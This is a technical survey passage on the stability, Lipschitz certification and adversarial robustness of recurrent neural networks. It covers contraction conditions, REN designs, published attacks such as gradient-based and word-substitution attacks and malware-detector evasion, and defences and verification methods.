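where h and h′ are the states in the two runs, K is a positive constant and α is at least 0 and below 1. The same K and α must work for every pair of starting states and every input sequence. If K is above 1, the difference may grow for a while before it shrinks.

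Researchers who build reservoirs usually want them to have the echo state property, which means the network's state eventually depends only on the inputs, not on its starting state. Revay and colleagues treat this as another name for contraction, but the usual definition sets no minimum rate at which the starting state's influence must fade. A tanh unit with a weight of exactly 1 has the echo state property without being contracting. With no input, its state takes about 100 steps to fall from 1 to 0.12, and the decay slows further as the state approaches zero.

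Input-to-state stability bounds the size of the state in a single run by the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting state and fades with time, and the other increases with the largest input so far. Bonassi (2023), in *Reconciling Deep Learning and Control Theory*, also uses a weaker "practical" version, which adds a constant to the bound. The practical version barely constrains plain tanh networks. Their activity always lies between −1 and 1, so even a chaotic network satisfies it.

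The incremental version of input-to-state stability is stronger. It compares two runs whose starting states and inputs may differ, and bounds the distance between them by a term that fades over time plus a term that grows with the largest difference between the inputs. If the inputs are identical, the runs converge. If the network rests at zero when it has no input, comparing any run with that resting state gives ordinary input-to-state stability.

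A network has an ℓ2 gain of at most γ if the norm of its output is at most γ times the norm of its input, plus a term that depends on the starting state. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps. If the same inequality holds for the differences in input and output between any two runs from the same starting state, γ is a Lipschitz constant.

Contraction implies a finite Lipschitz constant if a change in the input moves the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and the readout is similarly limited. The converse does not hold, because a network could contain an unstable unit that is unaffected by the input and has no effect on the output. The network's output would then have a finite Lipschitz constant even though states with different starting points would diverge.

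### What the eigenvalues leave out

Reservoir builders often rescale W to a spectral radius below 1. In a linear network this ensures that an error dies out eventually, but the error can grow a great deal first. Take

W = [0.5, 10; 0, 0.5]

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, and the second unit drives the first with a weight of 10. A disturbance of 1 in the second unit produces errors of 10 and 0.5 in the first and second units after one step, 10 and 0.25 after two, and 7.5 and 0.125 after three. The error in the first unit does not fall below 1 until the eighth step. Some models of short-term memory use this kind of temporary amplification, but an engineer who reads the output after two steps gets an error ten times the original disturbance.

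Once the network has a squeezing function and an input, a small spectral radius does not even guarantee that errors die out. Consider a tanh network with

W = [2, −2; 2, −2]

Both eigenvalues are zero. Without external input, the two units receive the same recurrent input, so they are equal after one step. Their contributions then cancel, and the state is exactly zero after two steps. With constant external inputs of 2 to the first unit and 10 to the second, the second unit saturates near 1. This cancels the first unit's external input and leaves h₁(t+1) ≈ tanh(2h₁(t)), so the first unit settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it started.

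The network therefore has two lasting responses to the same input, so it is not contracting and lacks the echo state property. It is still input-to-state stable, because after two steps no unit can exceed five times the largest input. Keeping the state small therefore does not guarantee that the effect of a disturbance will fade.

The spectral norm gives a safe test. If the slope of f is never more than 1, as with tanh, then

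|f(Wh + Ux + b) − f(Wh′ + Ux + b)| ≤ ‖W‖ |h − h′|

so a spectral norm below 1 makes the network contracting for every input, with K equal to 1. The logistic function used in gates has a slope of at most ¼, so a plain network built from it needs only a norm below 4.

This test is sufficient but not necessary. The matrix with the weight of 10 has a norm of about 10.02, yet a tanh network that uses it is contracting. The difference in the second unit at least halves at every step, and as it disappears, the difference in the first unit dies out too. A change of units shows the contraction directly. Multiplying the second unit's activity by 100 before measuring distances changes the matrix to [0.5, 0.1; 0, 0.5], whose norm is 0.55, so the rescaled distances shrink by nearly 45 per cent at every step. Converting back to the original units gives K = 100, which is more than enough to cover the early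 growth. The more powerful stability tests search for such a change of units.

### Long memory and high gain

The linear unit h(t+1) = w h(t) + x(t), with w between 0 and 1, shows what contraction costs. Suppose that a faulty sensor makes every input wrong by e. After t steps the error in the state is

e (1 + w + w² + … + wᵗ⁻¹) = e (1 − wᵗ)/(1 − w)

which approaches e/(1 − w). The gain is therefore 1/(1 − w), and it rises together with the time that the unit retains an input.

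| w | Steps for a stored value to halve | Gain for a constant error | Growth of independent random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 7.1 |

A unit that remembers inputs for a long time also adds up their errors for a long time, though random errors partly cancel.

Scaling down the input shrinks the trace of an event and the accumulated error by the same factor, so the tension remains. With w = 0.99 and an input weight of 0.01, the gain is 1 instead of 100, but a brief event also leaves a trace one hundredth as large.

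*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for networks of any size. It assumes that each step shrinks the difference between states to at most λ times its size, and that an input error of size ε adds at most κε. The difference is then at most κε after one step, (1 + λ)κε after two, and never more than κε/(1 − λ). Multiplying this limit by the spectral norm of the readout weights bounds the output error.

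### Bounding the gain with matrix inequalities

That formula can be far too pessimistic because it takes the worst case at every step separately. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical for large networks. Revay and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even without recurrence, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. A compromise from robust control theory is to replace each unit's nonlinear function with an inequality that the function always satisfies.

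Let Δv be the difference between two runs in a unit's total input, and Δz the difference in its output. If the slope of f always lies between 0 and 1, then

Δz (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

The next ingredient is a measure of the distance between the two states, V = δhᵀ P δh, where the matrix P sets how heavily each direction counts. The change of units in the example above corresponds to a diagonal P with entries 1 and 10,000. If V falls at every step for all differences that satisfy the inequalities, the network is contracting. To limit the gain as well, the engineer requires

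V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ γ |δx(t)|² − (1/γ) |δy(t)|²

Summing this inequality over a run cancels all the values of V except the first and the last. The first is zero if the runs share a starting state, and the last is never negative, so Σ|δy|² ≤ γ² Σ|δx|², and γ is a valid Lipschitz constant.

To check the requirement for all possible differences at once, the engineer multiplies each unit's inequality by an adjustable positive number, adds the results, and checks whether a certain matrix has only positive eigenvalues. For a trained network, the unknowns are P, the multipliers and the bound γ, and a semidefinite programming solver can search for the smallest γ that passes this check. *Robustness analysis and training of recurrent neural networks using dissipativity theory* (Pauli, Berberich and Allgöwer, 2022) applies this approach to the ℓ2 gain and to H2 performance, which for a linear system measures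 the typical response to random noise. Pauli and colleagues also used matrix inequalities as constraints during training, which made the network more robust in their numerical example.

Training with such constraints is harder than checking a finished network, because the weights are also unknown and are multiplied by P and the multipliers. A change of variables can restore a solvable form, but the solver still has to run throughout training. According to *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025), this is often intractable for large networks.

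### Conditions for GRUs and LSTMs

Gates multiply one signal by another, so the test on W does not carry over to them. Bonassi derived conditions on the weights of GRUs and LSTMs, assuming that users scale every input to between −1 and 1. For a GRU, incremental input-to-state stability follows if

(‖F‖/4 + f̄) ‖R‖ + (1 + r̄) ‖Z‖ / (4(1 − z̄)) < 1

Here R holds the recurrent weights used to compute new content. F holds those of the gate that masks the old state during that computation, and Z holds those of the update gate, which sets how much of the old state to keep. The symbols f̄ and z̄ are the highest values the two gates can reach, and r̄ is the largest possible magnitude of the new content. Each norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The factor of 4 comes from the maximum slope of the gates' logistic function.

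The term 1 − z̄ plays the same role as 1 − w in the linear unit. If the update gate can reach 0.9 and r̄ is close to 1, ‖Z‖ must be below about 0.2, even if R is zero. If the gate can reach 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.02. A GRU that can hold information for a long time passes the test only if its state has very little influence on what it holds.

For an LSTM without a bias in its new content, ordinary input-to-state stability follows from

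f̄ + ō ī ‖R‖ < 1

where f̄, ō and ī are now the highest values of the forget, output and input gates, and ‖R‖ is a spectral norm. If the forget gate can reach 0.95 and the others 0.9, the recurrent weights R need a norm below about 0.06. The incremental version adds terms for the recurrent weights of the gates. In a stack of several layers, each layer has to meet its own condition.

These conditions assume that all the gates reach their worst values together, so a network that fails them may still be stable. Engineers can check them after training or penalize violations during training. Bonassi warns that the limits on sensitivity the proofs give are often too loose to use. Once a proof shows that a limit exists, numerical estimates can give a more useful figure, though without the same guarantee.

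### A tighter bound for plain networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) calculated Lipschitz bounds for runs of a fixed length. They unrolled the network into one layer per time step, applied the slope inequality to every unit in every layer, and used semidefinite programming to find the smallest bound consistent with all these inequalities. Their method counts the starting state as part of the input. This matters in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly restarts its model to plan the next few moves, so errors in the starting state never have time to fade.

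They bounded the last output instead of the whole output sequence, and repeated the calculation for each sequence length. A single ratio for the whole sequence can hide a sensitive step. Suppose the two inputs in a sequence change by 4 and 3, and the two outputs by 5 and 0. Both changes have norm 5, so the ratio for the whole sequence is 1. But the first output cannot depend on the second input, so the ratio for the first step is 5/4.

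Hamelbeck and Schiffer simulated three connected water tanks and trained 100 plain networks to predict the water levels from the inflows. They used 1,000 training sequences of 100 steps each and a penalty that pushed the spectral norm of W below 1. They then compared the certified bounds with the greatest sensitivity they could find in two searches, one that tried ten million random pairs of inputs and one that used gradients to look for the worst pair.

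For one-step sequences, the certified bound was less than 1 per cent above the worst case that the gradient search found. For long sequences, the gap settled at about 30 per cent. The true constant lies between the two figures, because a search can miss the worst case. Random sampling always gave lower figures than the gradient search, and the difference grew with sequence length, so relying on random tests would have made the networks seem safer than they were.

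Sensitivity was highest for short sequences, where the starting state still mattered, and levelled off after about 10 steps. Restricting the inputs to their normal range of −1 to 1 improved the bounds by only 1.1 per cent on average.

The 30 per cent figure is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated system and from networks that had already become contracting through training. The calculation also grows with the length of the sequence. For a network with 3 inputs and 10 units, a sequence of 100 steps requires a matrix with 1,310 rows.

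### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A Lipschitz constant becomes a certificate when it is combined with the margin of a decision. Suppose that a network classifies a recording by choosing the highest of several scores, and that the best score beats the runner-up by 2. An output change of norm d can close this gap by at most √2 d, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, an input change of norm r changes the output by at most 10r. The decision is therefore safe if

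√2 × 10 × r < 2

or r below about 0.14.

This norm is taken over the entire recording. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 100 steps with one input each, the certificate covers only about 0.014 per step. The network may well tolerate more, because the Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive point in the input space. Methods that follow the possible activity around one input can certify larger changes.

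Liu and colleagues built a similar certificate from their 1/(1 − λ) formula, but measured the margin in probabilities instead of scores. Their bound includes a factor of 1/√m for softmax, the function that turns m scores into probabilities, but this factor is too small when there are more than four classes. When two classes share nearly all the probability, a change in the scores can change the probabilities by half as much, however many other classes there are. For the ten classes of handwritten digits, one of their test cases, the stated sensitivity could be too low by a factor of up to 1.6. Measuring the margin in scores avoids this problem.

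### Networks that are bounded by construction

Designers can make instability impossible instead of testing a finished network for it. The simplest way is to scale W down whenever its spectral norm exceeds, say, 0.99, but this excludes the many contracting networks whose norm is above 1.

A better way is to train unconstrained parameters and compute the weights from them. For a single unit, setting w = tanh(θ) keeps w between −1 and 1 for any value of θ. Revay and colleagues found a similar method for large networks. They form the matrix XᵀX + εI from an unconstrained matrix X, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Its eigenvalues are always positive, as the matrix inequality requires. They then compute the network's weights from the blocks of this matrix. Every choice of X gives a contracting network, so ordinary gradient descent can train it without a solver.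 A longer version of the method also fixes the Lipschitz bound in advance.

The resulting model, the recurrent equilibrium network or REN, combines a linear state update with nonlinear units that also act on one another within a single time step. Computing their activity means solving

z = f(D z + C h + E x + b)

for z, which appears on both sides. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the condition for contraction already guarantees that this equation has exactly one solution.

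Solving the equation at every step is slow, so Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, replaced it with an ordinary deep network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The linear part has a gain below 1 on the path that feeds this network, so an error shrinks each time it travels around the loop. These two limits are less restrictive than they may seem, because training adjusts both parts together and can rescale the signals between them. Barbara and colleagues report training and running speeds up to ten times those of RENs, with similar accuracy in modelling, state estimation, control and image classification. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* instead shrinks the state of a REN while keeping its guarantees.

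In an antisymmetric network, the weight from one unit to another is the negative of the weight in the opposite direction. In the continuous-time system dh/dt = W h, such weights rotate an error without changing its size, so training gradients neither vanish nor explode. But a computer has to take finite steps, which make the error grow. With steps of 0.1 and a rotation rate of 1, the error grows by about half a per cent per step, or by a factor of roughly 145 over 1,000 steps. Designers therefore add a small decay.

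Without decay, an antisymmetric network is not contracting, and the effect of an input error that oscillates at the network's own rotation rate builds up indefinitely. Lipschitz recurrent networks include a separate linear term, as in dh/dt = A h + tanh(W h + U x + b). If A on its own shrinks every difference between two states at a rate of at least a, and a exceeds the spectral norm of W, the network is contracting.

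### The cost in accuracy and memory

A common objection to all these designs is that forcing a network to be stable limits what it can represent. Revay and colleagues tested this on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft. A shaker on the wing vibrated the structure while three sensors recorded the acceleration. Each network had about 118,000 parameters. The table gives their results for a version of the REN whose units can be computed one after another, without solving an equation.

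| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Highest sensitivity found | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2 |
| None set in advance | 91.0 | 16.2 |

The network in the last row was still contracting, and its error was slightly lower than an LSTM's. Small, deliberately chosen input changes revealed gains of 980 in a plain network and 290 in the LSTM. On this task, contraction therefore greatly reduced sensitivity without reducing accuracy. However, a tight bound of 10 on the gain nearly doubled the error.

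An earlier contracting design by the same group had an error of 24 per cent on this task, compared with 16 per cent for the REN. Both were contracting, so the earlier design did worse because it allowed a narrower choice of weights. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) states that RENs can approximate every contracting system with a finite Lipschitz constant. If so, the objection no longer applies to those systems.

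In some tasks, a network should forget its initial state. Revay and colleagues trained a contracting network to estimate the state of a simulated reaction at 51 points along a line, using one sensor in the middle and the known conditions at the ends. The network started from a completely wrong guess, but its error quickly died away. A direct simulation of the reaction from the same guess never converged to the true state.

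But a vibrating wing also loses the effects of its starting state, so the F-16 test could not show whether contraction reduces long-term memory. Bonassi argues that enforcing stability makes sense only if the system that produced the data is itself stable. A contracting network cannot reproduce chaos, and it cannot hold one of two values indefinitely, as the tanh unit with a weight of 1.1 can. Even a long but finite memory requires an α close to 1. If K is 1, keeping a tenth of a difference between states for 1,000 steps requires an α of at least 0.9977, at which 1/(1 − α) is about 430.

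Some tasks are impossible in principle for a contracting network, such as reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Two sequences that differ only in their first symbol need opposite answers forever, but their inputs are identical after that symbol, so contraction drives the network's two states together. Any readout with a finite Lipschitz constant must eventually give almost the same output for both. Tasks of this type are called state tracking, and Barbara and colleagues cite evidence that small nonlinear recurrent networks can solve some that large linear ones cannot.

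They also report that developers of language models with state-space layers consider built-in stability critical because it keeps the models from diverging over long sequences. Designs with certified gain limits exist for such layers, but as of 2025 nobody had tested them at scale. A local requirement is more suitable for a network that has to count or hold a decision. Errors below a stated size should die out around each stored value, and the stored values should stay far apart.

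## Random and worst-case input changes

A Lipschitz constant bounds a network's sensitivity over the whole input space, but users more often want to know how much the output changes when one particular recording, sentence or heartbeat is altered slightly. The answer depends heavily on whether the alteration is random or deliberately chosen.

Let g be the list of slopes of a score y with respect to each of the n input values. A small change δ moves the score by

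g · δ = |g| |δ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and g. An adversary points the change along g, which makes cos θ equal to 1. A random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to g, and its typical cos θ is only 1/√n. The worst small change therefore moves the score about √n times as far as a typical random change of the same norm. For 100 steps of 28 values each, n is 2,800 and the ratio is about 53. If typical noise moves a score by 0.1, a chosen change of the same norm could move it by about 5.3.

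The ratio can be smaller if the limit applies to each value separately. The most damaging change then moves every value by ε in the direction of its slope, which moves the score by ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random signs, the score typically moves by ε|g|. These differ by a factor of √n only if all the slopes have the same magnitude. In the one-unit network with w = 0.9, older inputs have smaller slopes, so the ratio levels off at about 4.4 as the sequence gets longer. An attacker gains less from a long input when the network forgets quickly.

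*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* compares the effects of random and gradient-based changes to images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks read each image one pixel at a time, over 784 steps. A Lipschitz recurrent network classified 98.4 per cent of the images correctly when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to every pixel. Its accuracy fell to 58.9 per cent when the gradient was used to choose changes of up to 0.1 per pixel that would increase its error.

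### Finding a damaging change

An attacker who knows the weights can find g with the same calculation that trains the network. For a network unrolled over T steps, the chain rule gives the effect of the input at step k on the loss L:

∂L/∂x(k) = [∂L/∂h(T)] · D(T−1)W ⋯ D(k+1)W · D(k)U

The factor D(k)U is the derivative of the next state, h(k+1), with respect to the input at step k, and each factor DW is the Jacobian of one later update, up to the one that produces h(T). Training uses similar derivatives to change the weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. One backward pass through the sequence gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs at every time step. The fast gradient sign method then adds ε times the sign of each gradient component to the corresponding input value. Because the gradient changes as the input changes,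 making several smaller changes and recalculating the gradient after each one usually increases the loss more.

The product of Jacobians also shows at which steps an attack would be most effective. If state errors shrink quickly, the last few inputs have nearly all the influence on a final decision, but if errors grow, an early change can do more harm than a late one.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) gave what they described as the first demonstration of adversarial inputs to recurrent networks. They trained an LSTM on a little over 2,000 film reviews to label each one positive or negative. The network represented each word as an embedding, a list of 128 numbers.

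Words are harder to alter than pixels because an arbitrary shift of a word's embedding rarely lands on another word. Papernot and colleagues therefore replaced one word at a time, searching a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matched the signs of the gradient, until the label changed. They changed the label of every training review, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words.

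The number of words replaced is more informative than the 100 per cent success rate, because the procedure kept replacing words until it succeeded. It did not require the new text to be grammatical or to keep its original meaning. In one example, the attack replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". A reader would still recognise a complaint, but after nine replacements a review might no longer express its original opinion. The network was also weak, with an accuracy of 78.21 per cent on reviews outside its training set.

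They also attacked a plain network that produced a sequence of outputs. To alter one output step, they looked for input values that had a large effect on that step and little on the others. In the example they showed, large changes to two input values altered two chosen outputs. They left a quantitative test to later work.

### Attacking a live sequence

These attacks all need the complete sequence, because the gradient at step k depends on what the network does at later steps. But someone tampering with a live signal has to choose how to change each value before the next value arrives.

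Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated this as a control problem, with the network as the machine and the perturbation as the control signal. The attacker picks a function V of the state that normally falls as the network settles on the right class. At each step, the attacker calculates how the current input affects V and changes the input in the direction that pushes V up:

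d = α sign(slope of V with respect to the current input)

The calculation needs only the present state and input, so the work per step stays constant. It is greedy, since it ignores how later steps will propagate the error. In one example with a two-unit GRU, the perturbation it produced still did about as well as one optimised over the whole sequence, and the two switched sign at the same times.

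Deka and colleagues trained a plain network with 56 units on MNIST, giving it each image as 28 rows of 28 pixels. Its accuracy was 96 per cent on clean images. Changes of at most 0.05 per pixel reduced this to 61.34 per cent, changes of 0.1 to 29.76 per cent, and changes of 0.3 to 10.29 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

They also attacked a GRU with 50 units that identified a person's activity from motion sensors, keeping every change below 0.15. The attack always changed the network's answer for sitting and standing, but succeeded only 21 per cent of the time for lying down. When they aimed for a specific wrong answer, the attack always changed standing to sitting but never changed walking to lying down. Activities that produce similar sensor readings were generally easier to confuse, so an average across activities can hide the fact that some decisions are very fragile and others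 fairly robust.

For film reviews, Deka and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to limit each replacement to one of 20 words that could plausibly follow the preceding four. Some of the altered reviews still made little sense, and the researchers gave examples instead of a success rate.

They also proved that a damaging perturbation exists whenever all state differences tend to grow. However, the condition they derive for a plain tanh network must hold at every possible state, which is impossible. A unit would need a self-connection so strong that its own activity could saturate it, and state differences shrink in a saturated unit. The evidence that plain tanh networks are vulnerable is therefore experimental.

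### Measuring the effect of random noise

The bound that Amini and colleagues proved on the expected squared output error is based on spectral norms and is loose, so they also derived an estimate that follows the network's actual activity. If P(t) is the covariance matrix of the state error, which records the size of the errors and how they vary together, then approximately

P(t+1) = J P(t) Jᵀ + B Σ Bᵀ

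Here J is the Jacobian for the current step, B holds the slopes of the next state with respect to the input, and Σ is the covariance of the input noise. The readout converts P into the variance of the output. For the one-unit network with w = 0.9, the formula reduces to p = 0.81p + s² in the long run. This gives the typical error of 2.3s found earlier.

The estimate is useful in training because the expected loss under noise is at most the clean loss plus a term that grows with the square root of the expected squared output error. Amini and colleagues therefore added the estimated output variance to the training loss as a penalty. They compared this method with three others on MNIST, using plain networks of 60 units and again splitting each image into 28 rows.

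| Training method | Noise level at 3% error | Noise level at 10% error | Spectral norm of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limited to 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.96 |
| Penalty on the loose bound | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Penalty on the estimated variance | 0.81 | 1.83 | 2.96 |

The network with guaranteed stability tolerated the least noise, partly because it was less accurate to begin with and so needed less noise to reach a given error rate. The guarantee also limits only W, whereas the effect of input noise depends on the input and readout weights too. A network can tolerate a norm near 3 over only 28 rows, especially if its activity rarely follows the directions in which errors grow.

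These noise levels do not show how much damage a change chosen to cause errors would do. The ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 10 per cent at a noise level of 0.62, whereas the similar network that Deka and colleagues attacked had an error rate of 39 per cent at an attack size of 0.05. The networks differed, and their pixel scales may have too. But even if one scale were three times the other, the random noise would have been several times larger than the attack and would still have done much less damage.

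### Noise in training as a regulariser

*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* adds noise to the state instead of the input, and only during training. The noise has an additive part and a part that is proportional to the rate at which the state is changing. Its benefit follows from a short calculation. A random kick ξ at one step reaches the final state as Φξ, where Φ is the product of the later Jacobians. Expanding the loss around the clean final state gives

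L(h + Φξ) ≈ L(h) + ∇L · Φξ + ½ (Φξ)ᵀ H (Φξ)

where H is the curvature of the loss. The middle term averages to zero because the noise is equally likely to push in either direction. The last term does not, and for a convex loss it is never negative. Training with noise therefore resembles training without it but with an added penalty on large products of Jacobians and on sharp curvature. (A further term arises from the curvature of the network itself, but it becomes negligible when the time steps are small.) A penalty of this kind is called a regulariser.

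Smaller Jacobian products also give a larger lower bound on the distance from a training example to the nearest input that the network would classify differently. But gradients vanish if these products become too small. The noise level has to balance these effects, and accuracy on clean inputs fell when the noise was too high.

The paper also proves that noise can stabilise an unstable system. In the simplest case, a difference between two runs grows at rate a without noise. If both runs share noise that multiplies this difference with strength σ, its typical growth rate becomes a − σ²/2. With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the rate is −0.025, so the difference usually dies away. The trained network runs without noise, so it loses this stabilisation in deployment and retains only the penalty's effect on the weights.

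The experiments compared five network designs with 128 units each. The table shows their percentage accuracy on MNIST, averaged over ten random starts. The last row is for the noisier of two training settings.

| Network | Clean | White noise, 0.1 | White noise, 0.3 | 10% defective pixels | Gradient attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric | 97.5 | 45.7 | 17.0 | 42.6 | 11.4 |
| Exponential | 96.7 | 86.7 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 19.7 |
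| Coupled oscillators | 99.1 | 96.6 | 32.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Lipschitz | 99.2 | 98.4 | 47.1 | 73.5 | 58.9 |
| Lipschitz with noise in training | 99.1 | 98.9 | 73.5 | 85.5 | 86.8 |

The designs had similar accuracy on clean inputs, but their accuracy differed widely with a small amount of noise. The antisymmetric network lost more than half its accuracy at the lowest noise level. The weights that keep its gradients from vanishing also let errors persist over the 784 steps.

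Training with noise improved every result in the table except accuracy on clean images, which fell by 0.1 points. The improvement against the gradient attack matters most, because the network was trained with random noise and not with gradient attacks. But the attack used a single gradient step, so 86.8 per cent is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against an attack with more steps. When the attack was 50 per cent larger, accuracy fell to 70.6 per cent.

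A second task was to separate normal from abnormal heartbeats in recordings from a patient with severe heart failure. At the highest level of additive noise, the coupled-oscillator network was 87.2 per cent accurate and the antisymmetric network 77.0 per cent. When the noise multiplied the signal instead, the antisymmetric network did better, with 91.2 per cent against 78.4 per cent for the coupled-oscillator network. The network trained with noise was the most accurate in both tests, at 92.6 and 96.5 per cent. The tests used only random noise and one patient's recordings, so they do not show how well the networks would withstand deliberate tampering with a medical monitor.

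### Defences for classifiers

Attackers have a strong motive to fool security software. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) studies an LSTM that detects malicious programs from their system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The network reads windows of 140 calls, and each call is one of 314 types. After training on 360,000 programs, it classified 91.81 per cent of new ones correctly.

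The attacks only added calls to this input, because removing one might stop the malicious program from working. Adding calls at random evaded detection 22.97 per cent of the time, even though it made the sequence 50 per cent longer. Using gradients to choose the calls succeeded every time with far fewer additions. An attacker without access to the weights could train a substitute network, attack that, and use the same sequence against the real detector. This approach worked 99.99 per cent of the time.

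Rosenberg and colleagues then tested several defences. Sequence squeezing groups calls with similar functions, reducing the 314 types to 157. The detector classifies both the original and the simplified sequence, and treats a large difference between the two scores as a sign of an attack. Another defence uses an ensemble of nine networks, each reading a different stretch of the sequence, on the assumption that an attacker cannot alter every stretch in the right way. Adversarial signatures are runs of five calls that occur only in known attacks. Adversarial training adds examples of attacks to the training data.

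The table gives the percentage of attacks that each defence stopped. In the first column, the attacker knows the network but not the defence. In the last, the attacker knows both and adapts.

| Defence | Attack with known weights | Attack through a substitute | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0 | 48.6 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble on different stretches | 86.3 | 56.8 | 22.7 |
| Nearest training example | 88.8 | 56.1 | 11.7 |
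| Adversarial signatures | 75.4 | 75.4 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial training | 48.3 | 12.4 | 11.2 |

Squeezing lowered accuracy on ordinary programs by one percentage point. The main result, a fall in successful attacks from 99.9 to about 15 per cent, holds only against an attacker unaware of the defence. Against an adaptive attacker, 61 per cent of attacks succeeded even with squeezing. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted an adaptive attack on squeezing as a failure if it did not succeed within ten attempts.

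Rosenberg and colleagues argue that an imperfect defence is still useful because it stops simple attacks and makes the others require more resources. This argument is reasonable when an attacker needs to get one specific program through. But an imperfect defence offers little protection against an attacker who has many malicious programs and needs only one to succeed, a situation Rosenberg and colleagues consider less realistic.

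A defence tuned to small, carefully chosen changes can make a network more vulnerable to large, random ones. The defence that classifies the nearest training example did best against the attacker who did not know about it, but it stopped only 40.6 per cent of random attacks, whereas the undefended network resisted 77 per cent.

### Verification by unrolling

Even if one attack fails, a better one may succeed. Verification tries to prove that no allowed change to the input alters the decision. For a classifier, this means trying to show that a lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bounds on all the other scores.

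The simplest method unrolls the network and calculates an interval for every unit at every step. Treating the units separately can make the intervals far too wide. Take two units without a squeezing function, with

W = [0.5, −0.5; 0.5, 0.5]

and suppose that each unit receives an input error of up to ε at every step. This matrix rotates an error and shrinks it by about 30 per cent, so neither unit can ever be wrong by more than 4ε. But interval arithmetic assumes that both units are at their worst values together and that the signs never cancel. Each new interval is then as wide as the last one plus the new input error. After 100 steps, the calculation allows an error of 100ε.

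Linear bound propagation keeps track of these cancellations. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe the procedure for plain networks. It first finds an interval for the total input v of each unit. Within that interval, it encloses the unit's nonlinear function between two straight lines. For ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, no enclosure is necessary unless the interval includes both signs. If v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is

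u(v − l)/(u − l)

and the lower line has the same slope but passes through zero. The vertical gap between them is −lu/(u − l). An interval from −1 to 1 leaves a gap of 0.5, and an interval from −0.1 to 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.05.

The procedure then works backwards from a class score, which is a weighted sum of the final activities. To find an upper limit, it replaces each activity with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes each v in terms of the previous state and the current input, and repeats the substitution back to the first step. The result is a linear function of the inputs alone. The maximum of this function is its value for the clean sequence plus, for every step, ε times the norm of the coefficients on that step's input. The same procedure gives the lower limit, with the upper and lower lines swapped.

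In the linear two-unit example, this would recover the true limit of 4ε. With nonlinear units, each gap between the lines adds uncertainty, which widens the intervals at the next step and so leaves larger gaps. If the excess compounded at 10 per cent per step, it would grow about 14,000-fold over 100 steps. The method may then fail to certify a long sequence even though the network handles it safely. A failed certificate leaves the network's safety on that sequence unknown, and finding an actual attack is a separate task.

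*POPQORN* (2019) applied this approach to plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs. It calculated certified limits for images, pen strokes and questions, and compared the limits for the image classifiers with attacks. The true robustness lies between the certified limit and the size of a successful attack. In the pen strokes, changes to earlier points tended to have smaller certified limits than changes to later ones. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) found the same for the earlier parts of images. The networks may have been more sensitive to their early inputs, but early changes also pass through more approximations, so certified limits alone cannot show whether they were.

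*POPQORN* measured how far the embedding of each word in a question could move without changing the network's classification. This distance can help rank words by importance, but it covers a word replacement only if the new word's embedding lies within it. It would not cover most of the substitutions that Papernot and colleagues used.

### Products and splits

An LSTM multiplies gates by stored or new values, so a verifier has to enclose a curved surface between two planes instead of a curve between two lines. Suppose a gate can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the value it multiplies from −1 to 1. At the centre, the true product is zero, but the best possible planes there still allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The error at the centre on each side is a quarter of the product of the two ranges, so it falls to 0.005 when both ranges are a tenth as wide. Products therefore loosen the bounds only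 slightly while the intervals are narrow, but the effect grows rapidly as they widen.

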